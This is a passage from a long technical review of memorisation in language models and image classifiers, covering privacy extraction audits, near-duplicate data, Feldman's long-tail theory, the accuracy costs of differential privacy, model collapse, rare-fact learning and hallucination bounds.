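Text that is copied many times is often formulaic, so comparing common and rare passages in existing data mixes the effects of repetition and predictability. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) left the data alone and added a second term to the training loss that pushes a model towards confident predictions on its training text. With ordinary training, the loss on the endings of rare passages was about 4.4 higher than on the endings of frequent ones. When the second term made up 80% of the objective, the loss fell for both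 groups and the gap narrowed to 2.5. The loss also fell on passages that occurred only once. Rare passages were still harder to recall, but without a matched comparison it is unclear how much of the gap is due to memorisation.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared a set number of times, from 1 to 50. They trained each model on the data three times, so five copies meant 15 exposures. They then gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether that address or number appeared in its output.

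The number of copies needed for extraction differed greatly between models. Llama-3.2-1B output 16.4% of the values with 5 copies, 64.4% with 10 and 94.7% with 20. Gemma-3-1B output almost none with 10 copies, 7.7% with 20 and 61.7% with 50. The researchers had used different values for each number of copies, so they also repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 values throughout. That model output 0% of the values after 1 copy, 36% after 5, 90% after 10 and 98% after 50.

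Membership-inference scores, which estimate whether a passage was in the training data, were poor at predicting which values a model would reveal. Noor and colleagues compared pairs of values, one that a model revealed and one that it did not. One such score ranked the revealed value higher in 54% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The loss did somewhat better, at 69%. In separate tests on several models, the same membership-inference score had distinguished training values from unseen ones in over 96% of pairs. A training example can thus leave a clear statistical trace without being easy to extract, as with the letter.

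Differentially private training, which limits each example's gradient and adds random noise, prevented extraction in all 9,600 trials, even when the training data contained 50 copies of a passage. But it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on a language-understanding task from 79% to 47%.

### Predicting memorisation before training

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) found that they could largely predict which sequences a model would memorise, even among those that appeared only once, so memorisation depends on more than the number of copies. They fine-tuned models on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources and recorded which ones the models could then complete word for word. After removing duplicates and sequences the model could already complete, they trained a classifier on features such as how well the original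 model predicted a sequence and how much one training step on it lowered the loss. For Pythia-1.4B, the classifier ranked a memorised sequence above a non-memorised one in 90% to 99.9% of pairs, depending on the source.

On average, the memorised sequences were more predictable and more compressible than the rest, and the models learned them faster. A high memorisation score requires almost the reverse, because the score can be high only if the model does badly on an example when that example is left out of training. The extractable passages are often those the model needed only a little training on to repeat.

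The memorised sequences also tended to share phrases with other training data, so a passage with no duplicates can still consist of common parts. For mathematical web pages that the model learned quickly, the eight-token phrases in the ending of a memorised sequence typically occurred about 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. For sequences that were about equally easy to learn but that the model did not memorise, the figure was 35.

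The classifier's usefulness depends on the data. With Pythia-1.4B, checking the riskiest 1% of sequences would find about 95% of the memorised ones in general web text, but only 7% in chatbot conversations. Borkar and colleagues also removed the riskiest 10% and fine-tuned a Qwen model again. The share of sequences it memorised fell from 0.039% to zero on web text, from 3.72% to 1.87% on code and from 4.87% to 2.90% on conversations. Removing a random 10% changed these rates by 7% or less. The model's perplexity on similar text rose by at most 1.6%, so deletion did little harm on average, though a loss confined to a few rare cases would not show up in this measure.

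Larger models memorised more of the same data. Across Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the number of memorised sequences by a factor of about 2.5 to 7, depending on the data. The largest model memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences the smallest did, plus many others. Testing a small model can therefore identify only some of the passages at risk in a large one.

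### Near-duplicates

A passage that appears once in its exact form may appear many times with small changes. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted 100-token passages and altered copies of them into training data, then found how many exact copies would make the original equally easy to recognise as training data. Across four models with one to three billion parameters, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted as at least 0.60 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. Preserving the meaning made little difference, so paraphrases mattered mainly through the words they shared with the original.

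Deduplication misses many of these altered copies. Common methods remove exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but changing one token in each quarter of a 100-token passage leaves no unchanged stretch that long. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a large dataset whose developers had already removed duplicate documents. They found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies with about 10% of their tokens changed. If each altered copy contributes 0.6 to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and these effects add up, the altered copies together contribute more than the exact ones.

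Near-duplicates also complicate the log-linear relationship between the number of copies and memorisation. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examined duplicated sequences in the Pile, the dataset behind several studies of that relationship. Almost 30% of these sequences had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Some of the effect those studies attribute to exact copies may therefore come from near-duplicates.

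### Passages that a single test can miss

The result of an extraction test can also depend on when someone runs it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed passages that appeared once, early in the training of two models. They chose complex passages, which a standard compression program could shrink by no more than 20%. At regular intervals, they gave each model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens.

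The models could not reproduce the vast majority of these passages. For those they partly reproduced, the number of edits rose and fell without any overall trend. Some passages that looked forgotten came back thousands of steps later, although the model had not seen them again. Small random changes to the weights could also bring passages back. Duan and colleagues conclude that the information had stayed in the weights.

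Near-duplicates are another possible explanation. The published examples include an automated chat message about Spanish-language help channels and a blog's product disclaimer, both kinds of text that recur with small changes. The researchers excluded passages that shared 30 or more tokens with another training example, but templates with more frequent changes would have passed this check. Speck and Shepard's evidence that the effect of a single exposure fades also fits this explanation, although it comes from a much smaller model. Under either explanation, one failed extraction test at the end of training does not establish that a passage is gone from the model.

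### What a count of copies says about privacy risk

If a passage appears many times in the training data, that is a good reason to remove the duplicates. When a fine-tuning set contains ten copies of a phone number, some small models reveal it more often than not, and removing nine of the copies takes little effort. A typical passage that appears only once is unlikely to be extracted, but it still can be, especially if it follows a template or is otherwise easy to predict.

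A model is more likely to repeat a private detail the more often that detail occurs in the training data, even if each page containing it occurs only once. A program that compares whole pages may miss the repetition of a phone number that appears on 20 different web pages. An exact search for a passage can also understate the risk. If 30 pages contain the same contact notice with a tenth of the words changed each time, the model could memorize the notice about as well as if the data contained 18 exact copies, even if the search finds only one.

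The number of training passes also matters, because a model that goes through its data three times is trained three times on a passage that appears only once. A number of copies that is safe for one model is not necessarily safe for another. With ten copies, Llama-3.2-1B revealed most of the private values, while Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none. The most-copied text in a dataset is often licences and code templates, which a model may repeat constantly without exposing anyone's private information.

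For sensitive data, a more reliable check is to hold back some comparable records, train on the rest, and compare how often the model completes records from each group. The check should use the actual model and number of training passes, with several outputs per record. If the model completes the training records no more often than the held-back ones, that is evidence that the tested method can't easily extract them, but the records may still have affected the model.

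## When accuracy depends on memorising rare examples

Memorisation creates privacy risks, but preventing it can make a model less accurate on new data. Image classifiers often get 95% to 100% of their training examples right but only 50% to 80% of new ones, which suggests that they have memorised many labels they could not have predicted. Regularisation, the traditional remedy, penalises complicated solutions so that the model does not fit errors and oddities. But the most accurate models usually fit nearly all their training data, including the oddities. Feldman attributes this to the long tail, in which some oddities are the only training examples of a kind that will turn up again.

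### What a subgroup seen once is worth

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subgroups, such as photographs of one bird species from a particular angle. All examples in a subgroup share a label, and the learning algorithm has no advance information about which subgroups are common. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1/n of all photographs and supplies one of the n training photographs. About one in n new photographs will also come from this subgroup, and the model may well misclassify them unless it has learned from that one example. One such subgroup hardly affects overall accuracy, but a long-tailed dataset can contain thousands of them.

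Feldman's theorem gives a minimum for the total cost:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of unfitted singletons

A singleton is unfitted if the trained model gets its label wrong. The lowest achievable error is the error of the best possible algorithm given the same training data. This error is above zero because even that algorithm has to guess the labels of subgroups missing from the data. The full theorem adds similar terms for subgroups that appear twice, three times and so on.

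The coefficient τ₁ (tau-1) is the average frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup and E denotes an average. A subgroup with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula averages α, giving more weight to subgroups that are likely to appear once. In the basic version of the theory, a model that misclassifies a singleton also misclassifies the rest of its subgroup, so each misclassified singleton adds τ₁ to the expected error.

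Suppose a dataset has n = 50,000 examples, the model fails to fit 10,000 singletons, and τ₁ is 1/n. The model then loses 10,000 × 1/50,000, or 20 percentage points, of accuracy. Realistic values of τ₁ may be lower. For 50,000 examples from 50,000 Zipf-distributed subgroups, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n, which would reduce the loss to 9.4 points. Such a dataset would also have only about 8,500 singletons. An algorithm that guessed their labels from ten equally common classes would get a tenth of them right by chance, so its error would be about 7 points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

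For τ₁ to be of order 1/n, subgroups with frequencies near 1/n must make up a substantial share of the data, because much more common subgroups rarely appear only once and much rarer ones hardly ever appear again. Feldman proves that, for large n, τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data in subgroups with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n.

The theorem is about failing to fit an example, but deleting a singleton has much the same effect, because the model can then only guess its label from the rest of the data.

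### Why the model fits errors too

Some singletons come from subgroups so rare that they will practically never recur. Feldman considers a dataset in which half the data comes from subgroups with frequency 1/n and half from subgroups with frequency 1/n². With 50,000 examples, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Uncommon subgroups | Extremely rare subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subgroups | 25,000 | 1.25 billion |
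| Frequency of each | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Expected singletons | 9,200 | 25,000 |
| Accuracy lost if the model gets them all wrong | 18.4 points | 0.001 points |

Only about 27% of the singletons are worth fitting, which makes τ₁ about 0.27/n. An algorithm that could identify them could ignore the other 25,000 and lose almost no accuracy. But every singleton's subgroup has appeared exactly once, so the algorithm cannot use the counts to tell an uncommon subgroup from an extremely rare one. It has to fit all 34,000 to avoid losing 18 points.

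Mislabelled singletons raise the same problem. If nothing else in the data indicates the correct label, the best strategy is to accept the given label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Feldman accounts for noise by multiplying the expected error from each unfitted singleton by a margin, which is the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. This reduces the expected error by 12% if the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02, and by 90% if they are 0.5 and 0.4. When a mislabelled photograph comes from a common subgroup, correctly labelled photographs of the same kind reveal the error, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

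These results apply to an algorithm that has only the dataset to go on. A person who recognises the crab in a photograph labelled "lobster" can correct the label without losing a useful exception. The training process may also help distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. *APEX* (2026), a paper on probing neural networks, cites evidence from *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* that models learn atypical and mislabelled examples differently over the course of training. Li and colleagues describe a test by Carlini and colleagues that looks for examples on which different models agree and which small adversarial changes do not easily disturb. An example that passes is more likely to be valid but rare than to be an outlier. Such methods use information that Feldman's model leaves out, so filtering with them could reduce accuracy less than the theorem suggests.

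### Assumptions and exceptions

Feldman's argument depends on several assumptions:

- The algorithm may know how frequencies are spread overall, but not which subgroups are common. A subgroup's label gives no information about its frequency.
- Subgroups do not overlap, and each has a single label.
- What the model learns from one example carries over to the rest of its subgroup. If this happens only partly, the cost of not fitting the example shrinks accordingly.
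- The rest of the data does not reveal the singleton's label. Otherwise the model can fit the example without memorising it.

Feldman proves that the third assumption holds for some linear classifiers. When subgroups are well separated, it also holds for nearest-neighbour methods, which give a new case the label of the most similar training example. The argument for deep networks is by analogy, because their final layers behave somewhat like both kinds of method.

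The argument fails if no subgroup has a frequency near 1/n, even if the data has many singletons. For example, suppose every subgroup either has a frequency below 1/(2n²) or is common enough to appear many times. Ignoring every singleton then lowers accuracy by at most 1/n in total, or 0.002 percentage points with 50,000 examples.

The argument also fails if subgroups share enough features. A classifier that has seen many kinds of duck may recognise an unfamiliar kind as a duck without memorising any example of it. High label noise weakens the argument too, because the margin can fall close to zero.

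Memorisation can be harmful when a model has learned a misleading shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue that networks often learn a simple rule that fits most of the data and memorise the exceptions. Suppose most training photographs of boats show water, and the model learns to recognise the water. If it then memorises the few photographs of boats on trailers, its training loss falls to almost zero, so further training does little to teach it the shape of a boat. If the model had not memorised those rare photographs, they could have corrected the shortcut.

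In earlier experiments by Arpit and colleagues (2017), several kinds of regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing their accuracy on real test data. This seemed to contradict the idea that memorisation helps. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%. Only two techniques left noticeable training errors, and with those, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy. The experiments therefore give little evidence about networks that do not memorise real labels.

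### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with their memorisation and influence scores. About 32% of ImageNet photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing those photographs lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6.

Removing the memorised photographs therefore reduced accuracy by only about 30% more than removing random ones. The memorised photographs included mislabelled ones and outliers as well as useful exceptions, so the useful ones may have contributed considerably more than the average. Dividing the 3.4 points by the 32% of the data removed gives an average loss of about 0.11/n per photograph, roughly a tenth of the 1/n in the example above. This suggests that 1/n would greatly overestimate the accuracy lost by deleting everything a model memorises, although it is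 not a measurement of τ₁, because many memorised photographs are not singletons.

A second experiment used the smaller dataset CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image in which memorising the training image considerably improved the model's accuracy on the test image. They removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained 100 new models. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, and this drop accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

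Removing the images lowered accuracy by at least 1.25/n per image on average, in line with the theory's prediction for useful singletons. However, the researchers had selected these images because they helped with particular test images, so the result does not show how much a typical rare image contributes. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are artefacts of how the dataset was assembled. The weaker pairs made up over 80% of the total, and most of them showed similar subjects in photographs from different series.

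The same search found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with little variety and thousands of examples per class. This fits the theory, which predicts little benefit from memorisation when the tail is short.

### Storing details that do not matter

Feldman's theorem concerns memorising labels, but a model may also have to store much of the example itself. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove this for simplified versions of text prediction and image labelling.

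In one of their tasks, a few features define each subgroup and the others are random. Suppose each example has 1,000 yes-or-no features, of which 30 define its subgroup. With one example, an algorithm cannot identify those 30, so it has to store information about nearly all 1,000. A second example from the same subgroup would differ from the first on about half of the 970 irrelevant features, and the algorithm could discard those. After five examples, it would have about 60 irrelevant features left that it could not rule out.

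Brown and colleagues prove that any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy on these tasks must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the whole dataset. Most of this information concerns singletons and is irrelevant to the task. The proof assumes that subgroups are independent of each other, which the researchers call a significant simplification for language and images. It does not guarantee that anyone could extract the information, but in experiments on artificial data, simple attacks on trained classifiers recovered over 97% of the singletons' features on average.

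A model needs to store fewer such details when it sees more examples of the same kind. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculate how quickly this need falls. When each subgroup is a cloud of points around a centre, a model with ten examples from a subgroup must store roughly a tenth as much irrelevant information as a model with one. In the task with a few defining features, each additional example cuts the amount to about a quarter. Both rates are calculated without slowly growing factors and hold only up to a limited number of examples.

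Instead of deleting a sensitive example that is the only one of its kind, developers could collect more examples like it. If a medical dataset contains one patient with a rare condition, a model may have to store details specific to that patient to be accurate. With 20 such patients, it could learn what they have in common and discard more of the details specific to each.

### Combining rare features

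A memorised example can also help with cases that look nothing like it, if the model can combine what it has learned from several examples. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves this for linear models, which add up a contribution from each feature.

Suppose a model has learned from many examples that common feature A adds 2 to the answer and common feature B adds 1. Rare feature C appears once in training, together with A, and the answer is 5, so C must add 3. Rare feature D appears once, together with B, and the answer is also 5, so D must add 4. The model can now predict 7 for an example with both C and D, although training included no such example. This works because most examples contain at most one rare feature, so any part of the answer that the common features don't explain must come from that feature. With noisy labels,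 an error in the only example of C would carry over to every prediction that involves C.

Zhou and colleagues then trained neural networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other writing systems, which were assigned the values 0 to 9 and each shown only once during training. Each test case contained two of these characters, which the networks had never seen together. The researchers compared ordinary training with training under strong weight decay, which regularises a network by shrinking its parameters.

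| How the network handled the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then added the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then combined them with a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then combined them with a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The networks that handled the images separately did well only when they had memorised the training data. The fourth network did badly even when it had memorised its training data, so memorisation was not enough without a suitable architecture. The test reused the exact character images from training, so it measured whether networks could recombine memorised items, not whether they could recognise new drawings of the same characters. Strong weight decay can also impair learning in other ways, though the training loss remained low.

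If large models combine features in this way, Feldman's calculation could underestimate the value of some rare examples, because it counts only their benefit within their own subgroup. The evidence so far comes from linear models and small networks.

### Compression, privacy and generated data

A model can lose accuracy on rare examples even when developers delete no data, because several common techniques limit how much it can memorise. One is compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs faster or uses less memory. Feldman cites experiments by Hooker and colleagues (2020) in which compression increased errors most on atypical examples and affected some groups more than others. A compressed model can therefore have nearly the same average accuracy as the original while doing much worse on rare cases.

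Differentially private training has a similar effect, strongest on the rarest subgroups, because it limits how far a single example can change a model's predictions. In one form of the guarantee, changing one label can multiply the probability of a prediction by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose ε is 1 and the rest of the data leaves ten labels equally likely for a singleton. On average, the model can then give the correct label at most 27% of the time. For a subgroup with two examples the limit is 74%, and with three or more this bound no longer restricts accuracy.

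Papernot and colleagues (2017) reported that private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Carlini and colleagues (2019) found that the images that private models got wrong and ordinary models got right were outliers or atypical. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy fell more for groups with less data.

Feldman's theory shows how such differences can arise. The table gives the added error when memorisation can raise an algorithm's probability of giving the correct label by at most 0.5. It assumes ten classes and subgroups whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

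| Subgroups | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the first two rows describe two groups of people in one dataset, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy under the same privacy rule. The third row shows that a group can also lose more accuracy because it is more varied, even if it has as much data as the first. Brown points out in *What must machine learning models memorize?* that data is often scarcest where people most want privacy. Li and colleagues add that privacy methods intended to stop models memorising noise also discard atypical examples that matter for fairness.

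More recent experiments still find large losses in accuracy, including the drop that Noor and colleagues measured after private fine-tuning. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports training an image classifier with a direct penalty on memorisation, using a version of ImageNet in which some classes had far fewer images than others. With the penalty, the model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while its accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. Because the classes it failed to learn could have dozens of images rather than just one, the penalty may have blocked other kinds of learning as well.

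Repeated training on generated text can also remove rare material, a problem known as model collapse. An idealised calculation shows why the tail is the first part to disappear. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, then generates a dataset of the same size on which the next model trains, with no original data. A singleton has about a 37% chance of being absent from the first generated dataset, because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is about 0.37 for large n. Once it is absent, no later model can learn it. The chance of losing a kind of example within ten rounds depends strongly on how many examples there were at the start:

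| Examples in the original data | Chance of loss within ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | About 3 in 100 million |

Real models also make mistakes, and settings that favour the most likely tokens would remove rare kinds faster. Including the original dataset in every round would prevent the singleton from being lost completely, because each new model would still train on it. But if the generated text accumulated across rounds, that one example would make up a shrinking share of the data.

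## Learning rare and surprising facts

A model can fail to learn a rare fact even when the training data includes it. It can also learn a surprising fact too broadly, so that the fact affects its answers to unrelated questions. A fact can therefore affect the model less or more than its share of the data would suggest.

### How often a fact has to appear

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000. Its accuracy rose by an average of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

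To test whether the documents themselves made the difference, the researchers removed those relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data, and retrained a smaller model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had had few, because the original model got most of those wrong anyway. Deleting the only documents about a rare fact would therefore have had little effect on this model's accuracy.

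Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. Newer models are far smaller, yet they had stored most of the rare facts tested in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which covered 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. A stored fact counted as recalled only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without that text.

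*Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall differently, as the share of the reference facts that a model produced about a person, place or other entity. The table compares the least and most popular subjects in each study.

| Model and measure | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |
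| Gemini 3 Pro, stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4, reference facts produced | 24.2% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reference facts produced | 26.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, reference facts produced | 7.5% | 8.1% |

For the strongest models, the main difficulty with rare facts now seems to be recalling them. The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring, which counts a fact as recalled only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. If the questions were independent, a model that answered 96% of them correctly for popular facts and 89% for rare ones would recall 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones. The "rare" facts came from the least-viewed fifth of the sampled Wikipedia pages, and many websites copy Wikipedia, so probably few of these facts appear only once in the training data.

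In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked the OLMo 2 models multiple-choice questions about entities whose names appear exactly once in the training data. The models answered 54% correctly, while a simple classifier using their internal activations scored 84%. The gap narrowed in larger models. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers trained the classifier for its task, but they suggest that one appearance can leave more information in a model than its answers show.

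Model size and frequency can partly substitute for each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other symbols are fitted constants. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic raised quality by about 0.08, and a tenfold increase in the size of a Llama model raised it by about 0.22. A Llama model would therefore have to be about 2.3 times as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as much literature. The number of works is only a proxy for how often the topic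 appears in the training data.

### Why a model can skip a whole source

These curves average over many different facts. When the facts in a source are all about equally common, a model may learn almost none of them until their share of the data passes a threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) demonstrated this with biographies of invented people mixed into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer.

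A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the data but reached about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. These shares are high because the models were small and there were so many facts to store. The threshold for a single biography was about one part in a million of the data for the smaller model, and between one part in 3.2 million and one in 4.3 million for the larger.

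Longer training did not help much. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. Noor and colleagues' fine-tuned models, by contrast, could often reproduce a phone number after a few dozen exposures. Those models were larger and had far less other material to learn at the same time, so the number of exposures alone does not determine whether a model learns a fact.

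Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as having limited storage. The average loss is lowest when each bit of storage holds whatever reduces the loss most. Suppose biographies make up 10% of the data and contain a million equally common facts. A stored bit about one fact helps with one prediction in ten million, so it lowers the average loss by 1 × 10⁻⁷ bits. If the same bit could instead lower the loss on web text by 2 × 10⁻⁷, it would lower the average loss by 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, because web text is 90% of the data. The model then does best by storing web patterns and no biographies.

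| Share of biographies | Value of a bit spent on a fact | Value of a bit spent on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 20%, every fact becomes worth storing at once because all of them are equally common. A larger model has already stored the most useful web patterns, so using an extra bit of capacity for web text reduces its loss by less, and the threshold frequency at which a fact is worth storing is lower. If loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), this threshold is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 19 times as rare. On synthetic biographies, they measured a factor of about 14.

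The theory assumes that training makes the best possible use of the space, which real training may not do. Real sources also contain facts that differ in frequency and difficulty, so a model's accuracy on a whole source may rise smoothly even if each fact has a threshold. Still, on real trivia questions, larger models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families generally reached a given accuracy on less popular subjects than smaller models did, roughly as the formula predicts.

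Removing data can therefore increase the number of facts a model learns. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of the 1.28 million biographies but gave them the same share of the training mixture, each one appeared twice as often, and accuracy across the full set rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy stayed near zero. The researchers also tested a method that doesn't discard any facts. They supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with compact versions that listed only a name, birth date and occupation. This increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times while the biographies' share of the mixture stayed the same.

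A filter that removes some of the documents about every fact could therefore push many facts below the threshold at once. A test on a small model might not detect the loss, because the model may not have learned those facts even without the filter.

### Singletons and invented answers

When a model has not learned a fact, it may invent one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) link how often this happens to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Their argument applies to arbitrary facts, which no general rule can predict. The publication year of *The Shining*, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is arbitrary in this sense, unlike the answer to a sum.

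Suppose a million training documents each contain one arbitrary fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the share of examples in a sample that appear only once roughly equals the share of future examples that will be new, so about 20% of the facts in new documents will be missing from the training data.

A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match real frequencies, has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. It has no way to tell which of those are true, and nearly all the plausible ones are false, since a book has one publication year and many possible wrong ones. About 20% of the facts the model generates will therefore be inventions. Under certain assumptions about how probable the unseen facts are, the formal bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

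rate of invention ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With n = 1,000,000 and 100,000 possible falsehoods for every true fact, the last two terms come to 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then invent at least 19% of the facts it generates. If the model were miscalibrated by 10 percentage points, the minimum would be 9%.

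The number of singletons indicates how many other facts are missing from the data. The singletons themselves are not necessarily the facts that the model gets wrong, so the theorem is no reason to delete them. Deleting them would remove the model's only source for those facts. It would also break the theorem's assumption that the training data is a random sample of the text to be predicted.

The bound also applies to a pretrained model that generates text without a prompt. Later training can make the model invent facts less often by making it less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala point to GPT-4, whose post-training reduced inventions and worsened calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that a model invented fewer facts after its probability was deliberately shifted towards facts it had learned well.

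The theorem doesn't explain every invented fact either. Most scholarly articles appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. The models that Smith and colleagues tested still invented them, more often when the topic was obscure or the model was small. Limited capacity and poor recall are more likely causes of these invented references.

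### When a surprising fact spreads

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite problem, in which a model applies a new fact where it does not belong. They used 1,320 short texts, ranging from true statements to scrambled words, each containing one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. For each text, they trained a separate copy of a model, including the text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples.

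One text made odd claims about hurricanes and ended by linking the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a PaLM 2 model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this effect priming and measure it as follows:

priming score = average over test prompts of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

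If training raises the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" from 0.00001 to 0.001, the score for that prompt is 100. Outputs can look the same despite a high score, since the model in this example would still give another colour 999 times out of 1,000.

The best predictor of priming was the probability that the original model assigned to the keyword in the new text. Texts often caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among texts that shared a keyword, so the difference between common and unusual words does not fully explain it. The effect was much weaker when the test prompts were about a different theme, such as countries or jobs after a text about a colour.

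The size of each training step cannot explain the difference, because a keyword with a probability of 0.001 gets only a slightly stronger upward push than one at 0.1. But the total change needed to learn the text is much larger for the surprising keyword. A keyword that starts at 0.001 needs its odds to rise 999-fold to reach a probability of 0.5, while one that starts at 0.1 needs a 9-fold rise. If the whole change carried over to a prompt about sand, the odds of "vermilion" there would rise by the same factors. Priming increased along with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues say the mechanism is still unclear.

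The link between surprise and priming appeared after only three presentations, spaced 20 batches apart. That is still far more concentrated than most pretraining. Speck and Shepard found that a single exposure had no measurable effect by the end of training. Priming is therefore a more realistic concern in fine-tuning or in later updates with small batches.

### Two ways to limit the spread

The first remedy, which Sun and colleagues call a "stepping-stone" strategy, is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, the rewritten text might say that people associate joy with a bright, slightly orange red before calling that colour vermilion. The claim is the same, but the surprise is spread over several words.

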